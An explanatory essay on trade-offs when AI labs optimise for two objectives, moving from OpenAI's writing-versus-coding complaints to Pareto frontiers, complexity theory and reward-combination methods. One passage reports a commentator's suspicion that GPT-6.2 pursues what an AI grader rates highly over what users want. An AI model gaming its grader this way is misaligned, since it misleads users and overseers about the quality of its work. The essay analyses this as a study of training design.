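# Whether an AI lab should optimise for two objectives at once, and what causes the trade-offs between them

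## What does it mean to optimise for two objectives?

Multi-objective optimisation is the search for results that do well on two or more goals at once. AI companies face this problem because they sell one model for many kinds of work. They want it to write correct code, explain itself clearly, refuse dangerous requests and cost little to run, but a gain on one goal often comes with a loss on another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is a recent example. At a developer town hall in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about users who found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

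Altman explained the loss by saying that OpenAI had chosen to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and had "limited bandwidth". He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, and thought that even models for coding should "write well, too". OpenAI's announcements fit his account. The company had presented GPT-4.5 as good at natural conversation and helpful for writing, whereas in its post on GPT-5.2 it focused on spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops*, went further and asked whether skill in one domain will now start to come at the expense of others. That would be a limit on what one model can do, rather than a result of where OpenAI chose to spend its effort, so a change of priorities would not remove it.

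### Objectives, metrics and rewards

An objective is something the lab wants more of, such as correct code or readable prose, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that the lab uses in place of an objective. For correct code, a common proxy metric is the share of tests that a program passes, though a program can pass every test and still crash on an input that nobody thought to try. For prose, one proxy metric is the score from a test called Bad Writing Habits, reported in NC-Bench's *GPT-5.4 (Reasoning)*, a page from a small benchmarking site. The test searches a model's fiction for clichés, purple prose, weak dialogue tags and similar faults, but a story can avoid all of them and still bore or confuse its reader.

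A question is machine-checkable if a program can decide it. A test suite decides whether code gives the expected outputs, and a proof checker decides whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps. No program can settle whether a paragraph is clear or whether a valid proof gives a mathematician any insight. The lack of a check for insight is one source of the current dispute over AI in mathematics.

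Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which such measurements change the model's behaviour. Suppose the task is to write a sorting program. The model produces eight attempts, and a test suite runs them all. The three that pass get a reward of 1, and the five that fail get 0. Training is designed to increase the reward, so the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the three successful ones more likely. The process then repeats with another task. The reward doesn't depend on how well the model explained its program.

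A lab that cares about both qualities can put both into the reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum, in which the lab multiplies each metric by a chosen weight and adds the results:

reward = *w* × coding score + (1 − *w*) × writing score

With a weight of *w* = 0.7 on coding, an output that scores 80 on coding and 60 on writing gets a combined score of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74. The weight sets the exchange rate between the two scores. At 0.7, gaining three points in coding offsets losing seven in writing, so training favours any trade that loses less writing per point of coding gained.

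A guardrail, by contrast, is a limit on a second metric that must hold while the lab raises the main one, or a check that can block a release. A lab might push coding as high as it can, provided that the writing score never drops below 65. A writing score of 60 would then be unacceptable, however much coding improved. Safety testing can provide the checks that block a release. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, OpenAI compared the model's scores on disallowed content with those of earlier models and found that most of the declines were not statistically significant. It traced one low score, for hateful content, to requests to translate offensive text, which do not break its rules. Such a comparison becomes a guardrail once the lab commits to withholding a model that fails it.

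### What happened to OpenAI's writing after GPT-5.2

On 3 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to the most-used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives numbers for its claims about accuracy but not for its claim about better writing. On questions from fields such as medicine, law and finance, the rate of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and by 19.7% when it could not. To support the claim about writing, OpenAI compared two short poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day at work, one from the old model and one from the new, and preferred the new one because it "builds emotion through observed detail". The company conceded that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". The update also involved a trade-off, since the new model refused fewer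 harmless requests but had mixed safety results, as The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reported.

GPT-5.4 followed two days later. The review *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* described many users who found its writing and personality much better, and who could now use it for writing and editing where earlier models had been no help. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 24 April. Testers at the online publication Every thought it wrote better than any OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 and the older GPT-4o. It was also the strongest model they had tried on their Senior Engineer Benchmark, where models must rewrite a messy codebase as an experienced engineer would. Its best run scored 62.5, while human senior engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s. OpenAI's own figures, reported by Glitchwire, also show an improvement in coding, with GPT-5.5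 scoring 82.7% on a test of command-line work, up from 75.1% for GPT-5.4.

By these accounts, prose and code improved together, but it is harder to say how much the prose improved. The phrase "since GPT-4.5" doesn't establish whether GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-4.5, as Altman had hoped it would. NC-Bench's *GPT-5.5 (Reasoning)* also gives the model 89.06% on detailed writing rules in the site's fault-finding test, slightly below the 90.15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. That gap may well be noise, since the five scores the site lists for a single scenario span anywhere from two to ten points. It may also be real, because a model's writing can become more pleasant to read even if its fiction uses a few more clichés.

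In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve the problem. *My GPT-6 Astra Review* (Shumer, 2026) praised it for answering "in plain English, unlike a lot of recent models". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that it also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

The complaints returned two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model set new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers found its summaries needlessly difficult to understand. The same testers admired its ability to spot problems that other models had missed. *深度实测 GPT-6.2* (Zhang, 2026), a hands-on test for the Chinese technology site ifanr, found it excellent at 3D modelling, games and web design but weak at writing and communication. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company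 had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed this, though he agreed that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. Altman made much the same admission as he had at the town hall ten months earlier, saying that the models were very smart but that OpenAI had more to do to make them "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

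### Three explanations of a trade-off

At least three different causes could produce a loss like GPT-5.2's, and they call for different remedies.

The two objectives may conflict, so that beyond some point improving one worsens the other. GPT-6.2 is a plausible example, though the conflict would be between readability and cost and would not involve coding. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from OpenAI, stresses that the models need fewer output tokens, the fragments of text for which customers pay. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guide for users describes Astra as more concise by default. A summary that skips the connecting steps is cheaper to produce and can be harder to follow. This is only a guess at what testers ran into. But if there is such a conflict, the lab can only decide how much clarity to give up for how much saving.

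Or the lab may have put too little effort into one objective, which is how Altman explains GPT-5.2. On this view, the model could have written better without coding worse if OpenAI had spent more staff time, computing power or training data on prose. "Limited bandwidth" is a trade-off of a sort, since an engineer who works on writing this week is not working on code. Hiring another engineer would ease that shortage of staff time, but it would not resolve a conflict between writing well and coding well.

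The remaining possibility is that the reward did not measure one of the objectives. If the reward depends only on whether code passes its tests, the explanation around the code can get worse without affecting the reward. More training on the same reward will not fix this. Mowshowitz suspects something close to this in GPT-6.2, which he found very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", even where that differed from what the user wanted. He inferred this from the model's behaviour in use, which is weaker evidence than examining the reward itself.

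OpenAI's later releases are evidence against a hard conflict between code and prose, at least at the level GPT-5.2 had reached. If better code had required worse prose, Every's testers should not have found GPT-5.5 ahead on both. The releases are much weaker evidence on whether neglect or poor measurement caused the problem. A lab that decides to take writing seriously will usually assign people to it, and one of the first things they will do is look for a way to measure it, so the lab ends up addressing both causes at once. The relapse in GPT-6.2 is slight evidence for poor measurement. OpenAI's chief executive had known about the problem for most of a year by then, which makes simple neglect less likely, and a lab can easily lose a quality again when its scores barely reflect it.

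### The Pareto frontier

Economists and engineers have a standard picture for these cases. The Pareto frontier, which takes its name from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of attainable results in which neither objective can improve without a loss in the other. Take three imaginary models, and suppose that A and B are on the frontier:

| Model | Coding | Writing | Weighted sum, equal weights | Weighted sum, 0.7 on coding | Weighted sum, 0.3 on coding |
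|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Moving from C to B involves no trade-off, because B scores five points higher on both coding and writing. No choice of weights makes C the best of the three, so a lab that ships C when it could have shipped B gives up performance unnecessarily. Moving from B to A does involve a trade-off, because the lab gains ten points of coding and loses ten points of writing. A is better if coding carries more than half the weight, B is better if it carries less, and they tie at equal weights. The right weight depends on what the lab wants the model for and can't be determined from the scores.

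Both kinds of move occur with real models when the two objectives are a high score and a low cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). That is a move from C to B. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, came within half a point of Astra's score on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 for about a fifth of the cost. Choosing between Sol and Astra is like choosing between A and B, although the difference in score is so small relative to the saving that most buyers will find the choice easy.

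Suppose a lab can compare only its last two models, B and then A. Coding rose by ten points and writing fell by ten, so the team concludes that better code requires worse prose. That may be correct. But the lab might also have been able to train a fourth model, with 80 on coding and 70 on writing, and missed it because nobody worked on prose or because the reward left prose out. The scores of A and B are the same in both cases. The frontier depends on all the models the lab could have trained with its data, computing power and methods, and the lab has seen only two of them. If the lab had gone straight from C to A, it could have been misled in a similar way. The team would have seen writing drop from 65 to 60 while coding rose from 65 to 80, and would not have learned that the first five points of coding could have come with better prose.

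It is also easier to prove that a model was short of the frontier than to prove that it was on it. One model that does better on both objectives is enough to prove the first, but a failed attempt to find such a model proves very little, since the next attempt might succeed. The frontier moves as methods improve and computing power grows. OpenAI built GPT-5.5 after months of further research, so that model's success on both objectives does not quite prove that OpenAI could have achieved both when it built GPT-5.2.

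To find out whether its model is on the frontier, a lab has to train several models from the same starting point and on the same budget, vary only the weight on writing, and plot their writing and coding scores. If writing improves across the series while coding holds steady, the original model was short of the frontier. But these scores are proxy metrics, so a model can gain ten points on writing by avoiding clichés, and its readers may not notice any difference.

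## Is optimising for two objectives harder than optimising for one?

Adding a second objective can make optimisation harder in three ways. Suppose a lab wants its coding model to write readable prose as well. The best coding score it can reach may fall, but not necessarily. Finding a good model may also take more computing power. The increase ranges from nothing to an astronomical amount, though a second objective sometimes reduces the computing power needed. Finally, the lab may end up with several good models and no agreed way to choose among them. This difficulty is almost always present, and more computing power does not remove it.

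### The best attainable score

Suppose a lab could list every model it is able to train and pick the one with the highest coding score. Now add the condition that the writing score must be at least 65. The condition strikes some models off the list and adds none, so the best coding score on the shorter list cannot exceed the best on the full list. If *X* is the set of attainable models, *S* the part of *X* that meets the condition, and *f* the coding score, then

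max of *f* over *S* ≤ max of *f* over *X*

Adding a condition doesn't lower the best coding score if a model with that score also meets the condition. In the earlier example, model A scored 80 on coding and 60 on writing, and model B scored 70 on both. Requiring at least 55 on writing leaves the best coding score at 80, because A passes. Requiring at least 65 rules A out, so the best coding score drops to B's 70. If the lab could also train a model that scored 80 on coding and 70 on writing, the best coding score would stay at 80 even with the stricter minimum.

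The same limit applies to a weighted sum, since no choice of weights can produce a coding score above the highest on the list. When many candidates tie for first place, adding a second objective often doesn't lower the coding score at all. For example, a tidy program and a messy one that does the same job both get full marks on a test suite, so a lab can choose the tidy one without losing a point.

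All this concerns the best model on the list, which training rarely finds. If a second objective helps the search, adding it can raise the coding score a lab actually gets, even though the best attainable score stays the same or falls.

### The cost of the search

Finding the shortest route across a road map is easy for a computer. The standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the starting point and keeps only the shortest route it has found to each junction. It can discard the others because whatever road comes next adds the same distance to all of them.

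If every road has a toll as well as a length, one route to a junction might be 10 km long with a toll of €5, and another 12 km long with a toll of €2. Either could be part of a route on the Pareto frontier, so the algorithm has to keep both, and the number of routes to keep can double at every junction.

Pierre Hansen built an extreme case in 1980, which Perny and Spanjaard (2012), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios*, describe. The traveller passes through a chain of *n* choices, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1. At choice *i*, one road adds 2^*i* to the distance and nothing to the toll, and the other adds nothing to the distance and 2^*i* to the toll. With three choices the amounts are 1, 2 and 4, and the eight possible routes have these totals:

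(0, 7), (1, 6), (2, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 2), (6, 1), (7, 0)

Every whole number has exactly one binary form, so each of the 2^*n* routes has a different distance. A route's distance and toll always add up to 2^*n* − 1, so if one route is shorter than another, its toll is higher by the same amount. All 2^*n* routes are therefore on the frontier. With fifty choices, there are more than a quadrillion routes. Hansen's chain is artificial, but frontiers of exponential size are possible in almost every multi-objective problem, according to *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* (2020).

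The length of the list is not the only obstacle. *Output-sensitive Complexity of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization* (2016) shows that the problem remains hard even if an algorithm is allowed more time for a longer list. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can list every undominated route in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the combined size of the map and the list. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

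A traveller needs only one route, though, and how hard it is to find depends on how the traveller specifies it. If the traveller wants to minimise a weighted sum of length and toll, each road gets a single number, and Dijkstra's algorithm can find the best route as easily as it finds the shortest one.

Finding the shortest route becomes NP-hard if the traveller has a fixed budget for tolls. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. The proof uses Partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a set of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6 and 8, which add up to 22. Build a chain of four choices in which the first adds either 3 to the distance or 3 to the toll, the second adds either 5 to the distance or 5 to the toll, and so on.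 The distance and toll of any route then total 22, so if the toll budget is 11, a route with a distance of at most 11 must have exactly 11 of each. Such a route splits the numbers into two equal groups, here 3 + 8 and 5 + 6. The same construction works for any such set, so a fast method for budgeted routes would also solve Partition quickly.

The weighted sum avoids this difficulty because it cannot reach every point on the frontier. In Hansen's chain, unequal weights always select one of the two extreme routes, and equal weights make all the routes tie, so no weights single out the route with costs (3, 4). Perny and Spanjaard give a less contrived example, in which an ambulance driver must choose among eleven routes without knowing which of two traffic patterns will occur. Six of the routes are undominated, but a weighted sum can select only four of them. If the costs are read as minutes,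 one of the other two takes nine minutes in either traffic pattern, and a cautious driver might well prefer it.

### Small approximate frontiers

Both Hansen's chain and the Partition puzzle depend on telling apart routes whose totals barely differ. If each of fifty choices added a whole number from 0 to 10 to the distance, the total distance could take only 501 values, so the frontier could contain at most 501 different pairs of totals.

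*On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2000) proves a general version of this observation. There is always a small set of solutions that comes close to matching every other solution. With a tolerance ε of 10%, for example, the set contains, for every possible route, one that is at most 10% worse on each objective. The size of the set grows only as a fixed power of the problem size and of 1/ε.

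Their proof divides the range of each cost into bands whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end, and keeps one solution from each occupied cell of the resulting grid. A simpler version for two costs keeps the route with the lowest toll in each band of distance. In a chain of fifty choices, distances run from 0 to just under 2^50. If each band spans 10%, 364 bands cover every distance from 1 upwards, and the zero-distance route needs its own band. At most 365 routes can therefore approximate the full set of about a quadrillion. The saving shrinks quickly with more objectives, because each one multiplies the number of cells by the number of bands.

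Finding the small set can still be hard. For shortest routes, *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2008) shows how to efficiently find a set at most twice as large as the smallest possible one. Guaranteeing a factor below two is NP-hard. For some other problems, even approximating the frontier is hard. A computer can easily find the cheapest set of links to cut to disconnect two points of a network. But Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that if each link has two separate costs, no efficient method can approximate the frontier to every accuracy a user might choose, unless P = NP.

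They also identified a large class of problems where extra objectives "add little to the complexity of the problem". In these problems, the costs are linear and any blend of two solutions is itself a solution. For example, a shipping company may be able to send 40% of its cargo by one route and 60% by another. The result doesn't cover the traveller in Hansen's chain, who must take each road entirely or not at all.

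### Choosing without a ranking

With one objective, either one of two candidates is better or they are tied. With two, a candidate dominates another only if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one, so dominance leaves many pairs unranked.

Suppose that a lab has 1,000 candidate models with random coding and writing scores, that the two scores are independent, and that there are no ties. On coding alone, exactly one candidate is best. To count the undominated candidates on both, line them up from the best coder to the worst. The candidate in place *k* is undominated only if it writes better than all *k* − 1 candidates ahead of it. Each of the first *k* candidates is equally likely to be the best writer among them, so the chance is 1/*k*. The expected number of undominated candidates is therefore

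1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5

An extension of the same calculation gives the numbers for more objectives:

| Independent objectives | Expected undominated candidates out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

*Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) gives an approximation for the average number of candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective. When the number of candidates *n* is large, it is (ln *n*)^(*d* − 1)/(*d* − 1)!, where *d* is the number of objectives. The paper also finds that dominance stops eliminating candidates at roughly 2.9 × ln *n* objectives, or about twenty for 1,000 candidates. With twenty objectives, on average only about one of the 1,000 still loses to another on every objective.

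The number of candidates that survive depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the best coders also tend to be the best writers, fewer candidates survive, and if the two rankings agree perfectly, only one does. If the rankings are exact opposites, as in Hansen's chain, every candidate survives. In real models the two skills are probably positively correlated, because more capable models tend to be better at many tasks at once.

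A weighted sum restores a complete ranking, but the lab still has to choose the weights, as it did with models A and B. This is the only kind of difficulty that arises with nearly every pair of objectives, and it disappears only when one candidate is best on both.

*On the influence of the number of objectives on the hardness* warns that the number of undominated candidates can be a misleading guide to how slow the search for them is. It instead examines how likely a small change is to improve on what the search already has. For a class of test problems with a single peak, it conjectures that an extra objective makes the search harder, but by too little to matter in practice.

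### When a second objective speeds up the search

Some researchers use multi-objectivization, which means adding an objective they do not care about to help them find the best solution on the one they do. *Specializing Meta Multi-Objectivization as Baseline for Software Engineering Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary multi-objective optimisation, which looks for a set of trade-offs, whereas multi-objectivization ends by selecting one solution on the original objective alone.

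Joshua Knowles, Richard Watson and David Corne introduced the idea in 2001 to help search algorithms avoid getting stuck at local optima. A local optimum is a solution that no small change can improve, although a better one exists further away. A hill-climber stops there because it accepts only improvements. They tested the idea on problems including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. They split the tour into two parts and treated the length of each part as an objective. The shortest tour stays on the frontier, because a tour that beat it on one part without losing on the other would be shorter overall.

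Suppose the two parts of a tour measure 60 km and 40 km, and a small change makes them 50 km and 55 km. An ordinary hill-climber rejects the change because the total rises from 100 km to 105 km. A two-objective hill-climber keeps the new tour because each version is shorter in one part. The next change may shorten the second part to 45 km, giving a total of 95 km that the ordinary hill-climber would never have reached. *Empirical Study on the Benefits of Multiobjectivization for Solving Single-Objective Problems* (2020) recounts that the two-objective version did better on this problem and on an artificial puzzle made of nested building blocks. Jensen's *Helper-objectives* (2004) reported similar gains on travelling salesman problems and factory scheduling for genetic algorithms, which breed new solutions from old ones.

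Experiments like these don't show whether the benefit comes from the problem, the extra objective or the algorithm. *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?* (Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues, 2007) settles this for one problem by proving how long the search takes. The candidates are strings of *n* zeros and ones. Most strings score one point per zero, which draws the search towards the string of all zeros. A path of strings made of ones followed by zeros (1000, 1100 and 1110 when *n* is 4) begins close to that string, and every string on the path scores *n* + 1. The string of all ones, at the far end of the path, has the highest score, *n* + 2.

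The algorithm flips each digit with probability 1/*n* and keeps the new string unless its score is lower. All the strings on the path have the same score, so the search moves back and forth along it at random. It needs on the order of *n*² successful moves to travel a distance of *n*, and each successful move takes about *n* attempts, so the expected time is of order *n*³.

Brockhoff and colleagues then added a second objective and let the algorithm keep every undominated string it had found:

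| Objectives | Time to find the optima |
|---|---|
| Original score alone | order *n*³ |
| Original score and number of ones | at most order *n*² log *n* |
| Original score and number of zeros | exponential, with high probability |
| Original score and its mirror image | at most order *n*² log *n* |

Counting ones breaks the ties on the path in favour of strings nearer the best string. Counting zeros favours strings farther from it, so the search moves back to the string of all zeros and can then reach the best string only by flipping at least a third of the digits at once. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and *n*² log *n* is about 46,000, though these formulas leave out constant factors.

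The most surprising result is in the last row. The mirror image swaps the roles of zeros and ones, so alone it is exactly as hard as the original. The two together are easier than either alone, because along the flat path of one score, the other score rises towards the goal. The contrast is greater with a different rule for flipping digits, under which the algorithm fails almost completely on either score alone but takes at most order *n*² steps on the pair. In a later journal version, Brockhoff, Friedrich and colleagues added experiments in which extra objectives helped or hurt problems that already had more than one.

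An extra objective can rank candidates that were tied, as on the path, or remove the ranking between candidates, as in the travelling salesman example. Removing a ranking helps if it was leading the search into a trap, and hurts if it was leading the search to the best solution.

A second objective can help a search even when it is designed without knowledge of the answer. Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes*, tested this with randomly generated helper objectives. Each helper had a single peak that was easy to find, and the search started there and moved through undominated neighbours towards the real goal. On rugged problems, this method found the best solution in 51.9% of runs, against 41.0% for the better of two conventional searches, which escape local optima by making random jumps. On the most rugged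 problems the lead shrank to 28.2% against 26.5%, and on the smoothest ones the method did worse than the better conventional search. Each problem had only 18 binary digits, so a computer could have checked all 262,144 possible solutions.

### What carries over to neural networks

A neural network learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training algorithm changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score fastest. These parameters vary continuously, whereas a traveller either takes a road or does not. The closest theory for two objectives is therefore that of gradient methods, in which a second objective adds much less difficulty than it does in finding shortest routes.

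Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, studied a method that looks at each step for a direction that improves every objective and stops at a Pareto-critical point, where no such direction exists. For smooth functions with many peaks and valleys, the kind relevant to neural networks, they proved that the method takes at most on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach a tolerance of ε, the same rate as with one objective. At that rate, a tolerance ten times tighter can take a hundred times as many steps. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, proved that no method of this type can beat that rate in the worst case.

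Multi-objective gradient descent needs *m* times as many gradients per step for *m* objectives as for one, according to *An incremental descent method for multi-objective optimization* (2021), so two objectives roughly double the computation per step. A fixed weighted sum avoids this because it is a single function with a single gradient, and Sampaio notes that all the usual single-objective convergence rates apply to it. In reinforcement learning, the main extra work for a lab that uses a weighted sum is measuring the second objective on every output.

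Optimising for two objectives can take longer than optimising for one, even when the convergence rates are the same. The guaranteed step size in Fliege and colleagues' proof depends on the objective whose slope changes most abruptly, so adding a second objective with a more abruptly changing slope can slow progress on the first. *Scaled Proximal Gradient Methods for Multiobjective Optimization* (2024) argues that a theoretical gap remains between methods for one objective and methods for several, and that this gap explains why objectives that are easy to optimise separately can be challenging together. The two gradients may also point in conflicting directions. Finally, a Pareto-critical point need not be on the frontier, so training from another starting point might produce a network that is better on both objectives.

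The results for shortest routes apply less well to training neural networks. Finding the best possible parameters for some very small networks is NP-hard even with one objective, so the problem is already hard before a second is added. The theorem about blends does not apply either, because averaging the parameters of two good networks does not reliably produce a good network.

The argument for small approximate frontiers does apply, because it does not depend on where the candidates come from. Suppose coding scores run from 50 to 100 and a lab ignores differences of less than 5%. Fifteen bands of that width cover the whole range, so at most fifteen models, the model that writes best in each band, can represent every available trade-off. The argument does not help the lab train those models. The limit on the best attainable score and the need to choose among undominated models also apply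 unchanged.

The flat path has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, although the running times for strings of digits do not transfer to gradient descent. The model described earlier made eight attempts at a sorting program and got a reward of 1 for each attempt that passed. On a harder task, all eight may fail and get 0, so the rewards don't distinguish between them. A second score could break the tie, for instance by counting how many of the individual tests each program passes. But a badly chosen score would favour the wrong attempts. For example, if the lab rewarded short programs, an empty file would score highest among the failures.

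## How are two rewards combined in training?

A lab can score every output on both coding and writing, but each training step can move the model's parameters in only one direction. The lab must therefore either combine the two scores into one reward or compute a gradient for each score and combine the gradients, unless it trains a separate model on each score and merges the models.

### Combining the scores

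Suppose a task has three possible answers. The first scores 10 on coding and 0 on writing, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If *a* is the coding score and *b* the writing score, the main methods lead to these results:

| Method | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b* | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Lower of the two scores | min(*a*, *b*) | (4, 4) |
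| Floor of 3 on the writing of every answer | *a* if *b* ≥ 3, otherwise 0 | (4, 4) |
| Floor of 3 on average writing | *a* + λ × (*b* − 3), with λ adjusted during training | a mix that averages (7, 3) |
| Strict priority for coding | *a*, with *b* used only to break ties | (10, 0) |

The first row shows the standard objection to weighted sums. With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the three answers are worth 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least a half, so one of the first two answers is always worth 5 or more. No choice of weights makes (4, 4) the best answer, although neither of the other answers beats it on both scores.

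Maximising the lower score does select the answer with 4 on both. This method needs the two scores to be on comparable scales, and it gives no credit for improving the higher one. An answer with 4 on coding and 9 on writing gets the same reward as an answer with 4 on both. Multiplying the scores is a milder alternative. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists it among the standard ways to combine rewards. The products here are 0, 0 and 16, so multiplying also selects (4, 4), and raising either score increases the reward as long as the other is above zero.

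A lab may instead want the best code among answers whose writing is good enough. If it sets a minimum writing score of 3, the first answer is eliminated, and (4, 4) then beats (0, 10) by 4 to 0 on coding. This minimum applies during training, unlike a check that blocks a release.

Training algorithms often enforce a floor with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable weight on the writing score. The algorithm raises λ while the average writing score is below the floor and lowers it when the average is above. Paunova's example is Safe RLHF, which trains a model on helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness and raises λ whenever average harm exceeds a limit.

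At any given λ, though, this reward is still a weighted sum, so it also never ranks (4, 4) highest. The three answers get rewards of 10 − 3λ, 7λ and 4 + λ. The first is best when λ is below 1 and the second when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, those two tie at 7, while (4, 4) gets only 5. So λ hovers around 1, and the model can meet the floor by giving the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Its average writing score is then 3, but 70% of its answers score 0 on writing. A lab that wants every answer to meet the floor has to build the floor into the reward for each answer, as in the third row of the table.

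Strict priority works well when the first score produces many ties, as with the tidy and messy programs that both pass every test. If the first score is finely graded, ties almost never happen, so the second score has hardly any influence. A looser version gives the second reward only if the first score reaches a threshold.

### When is an average good enough?

A defender of weighted sums can reply that (4, 4) was never worth having, because a model that gives the first answer half the time and the second answer the other half averages (5, 5), which is better on both scores. Language models generate words partly at random, so they can mix answers like this. If the lab cares only about averages, the frontier is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and (4, 4) lies below it. A weighted sum still cannot single out the midpoint of that line, just as it could not single out a middle route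 in Hansen's chain.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless raise the objection for language models in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They argue that a network's scores depend on its parameters so irregularly that no fixed reward weights will find the best trade-offs. This claim is about what training can reach in practice, so the arithmetic of mixing does not refute it.

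Averages are the right measure when the lab cares about a total. The cost of running a model depends on all the tokens it produces, so short answers to some users can offset a long answer to another. But a user who asks for a database query gets one query, which has to both return the right data and resist attackers who try to insert commands into it. These are the two objectives of SafeSQL, one of the tests Lu and colleagues use. A model that alternates between correct but insecure queries and secure but useless ones may have a good average even though none of its queries are usable.

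For objectives like these, the lab has to combine each answer's two scores before averaging over answers. If it averages first, the alternating model gets 5 on both scores and beats a model that gets 4 on both. If it takes the lower score of each answer first, every answer from the alternating model gets 0, so the alternating model loses.

### Conflicting gradients

The other approach is to combine the gradients, the directions in which each score improves fastest. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, meaning their inner product is negative. A small step along one then makes the other score worse.

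In a model with only two parameters, the coding gradient might be **g**₁ = (2, 0) and the writing gradient **g**₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2, so they conflict. An equally weighted sum of the two rewards adds the gradients, which gives (1, 1). A small step in that direction improves coding and leaves writing roughly unchanged.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. For the coding gradient the rule is

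**g**₁′ = **g**₁ − (**g**₁ · **g**₂ / |**g**₂|²) **g**₂

This turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). The same rule turns the writing gradient into (0, 1), and the sum is (1, 2).

An older method, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), is of the type whose running time Fliege and colleagues analysed. It takes a weighted average of the gradients, α**g**₁ + (1 − α)**g**₂, and chooses the α between 0 and 1 that makes the result as short as possible. Here α is 0.4 and the result is (0.2, 0.6). *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) explains why this odd-looking rule makes sense: it finds the direction that most improves whichever objective improves least. For a small step, the gains per unit of distance are:

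| Method | Direction | Gain in coding | Gain in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.63 | 0.63 |

MGDA gives more weight to objectives with small gradients, a known weakness that *MGDA-Decoupled* tries to repair. If the writing gradient were a tenth as long, MGDA would put 95% of the weight on writing. The extra weight is wasted when a gradient is small because the model has almost finished learning that objective.

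Yu and colleagues acknowledge that conflict alone is harmless, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for improving the sum of the scores. They argue that it does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the scores curve sharply. A step then improves the dominant objective less than its gradient predicts and harms the other more. In their experiments, PCGrad brought large gains, including more than 30 percentage points on reinforcement learning problems with many tasks.

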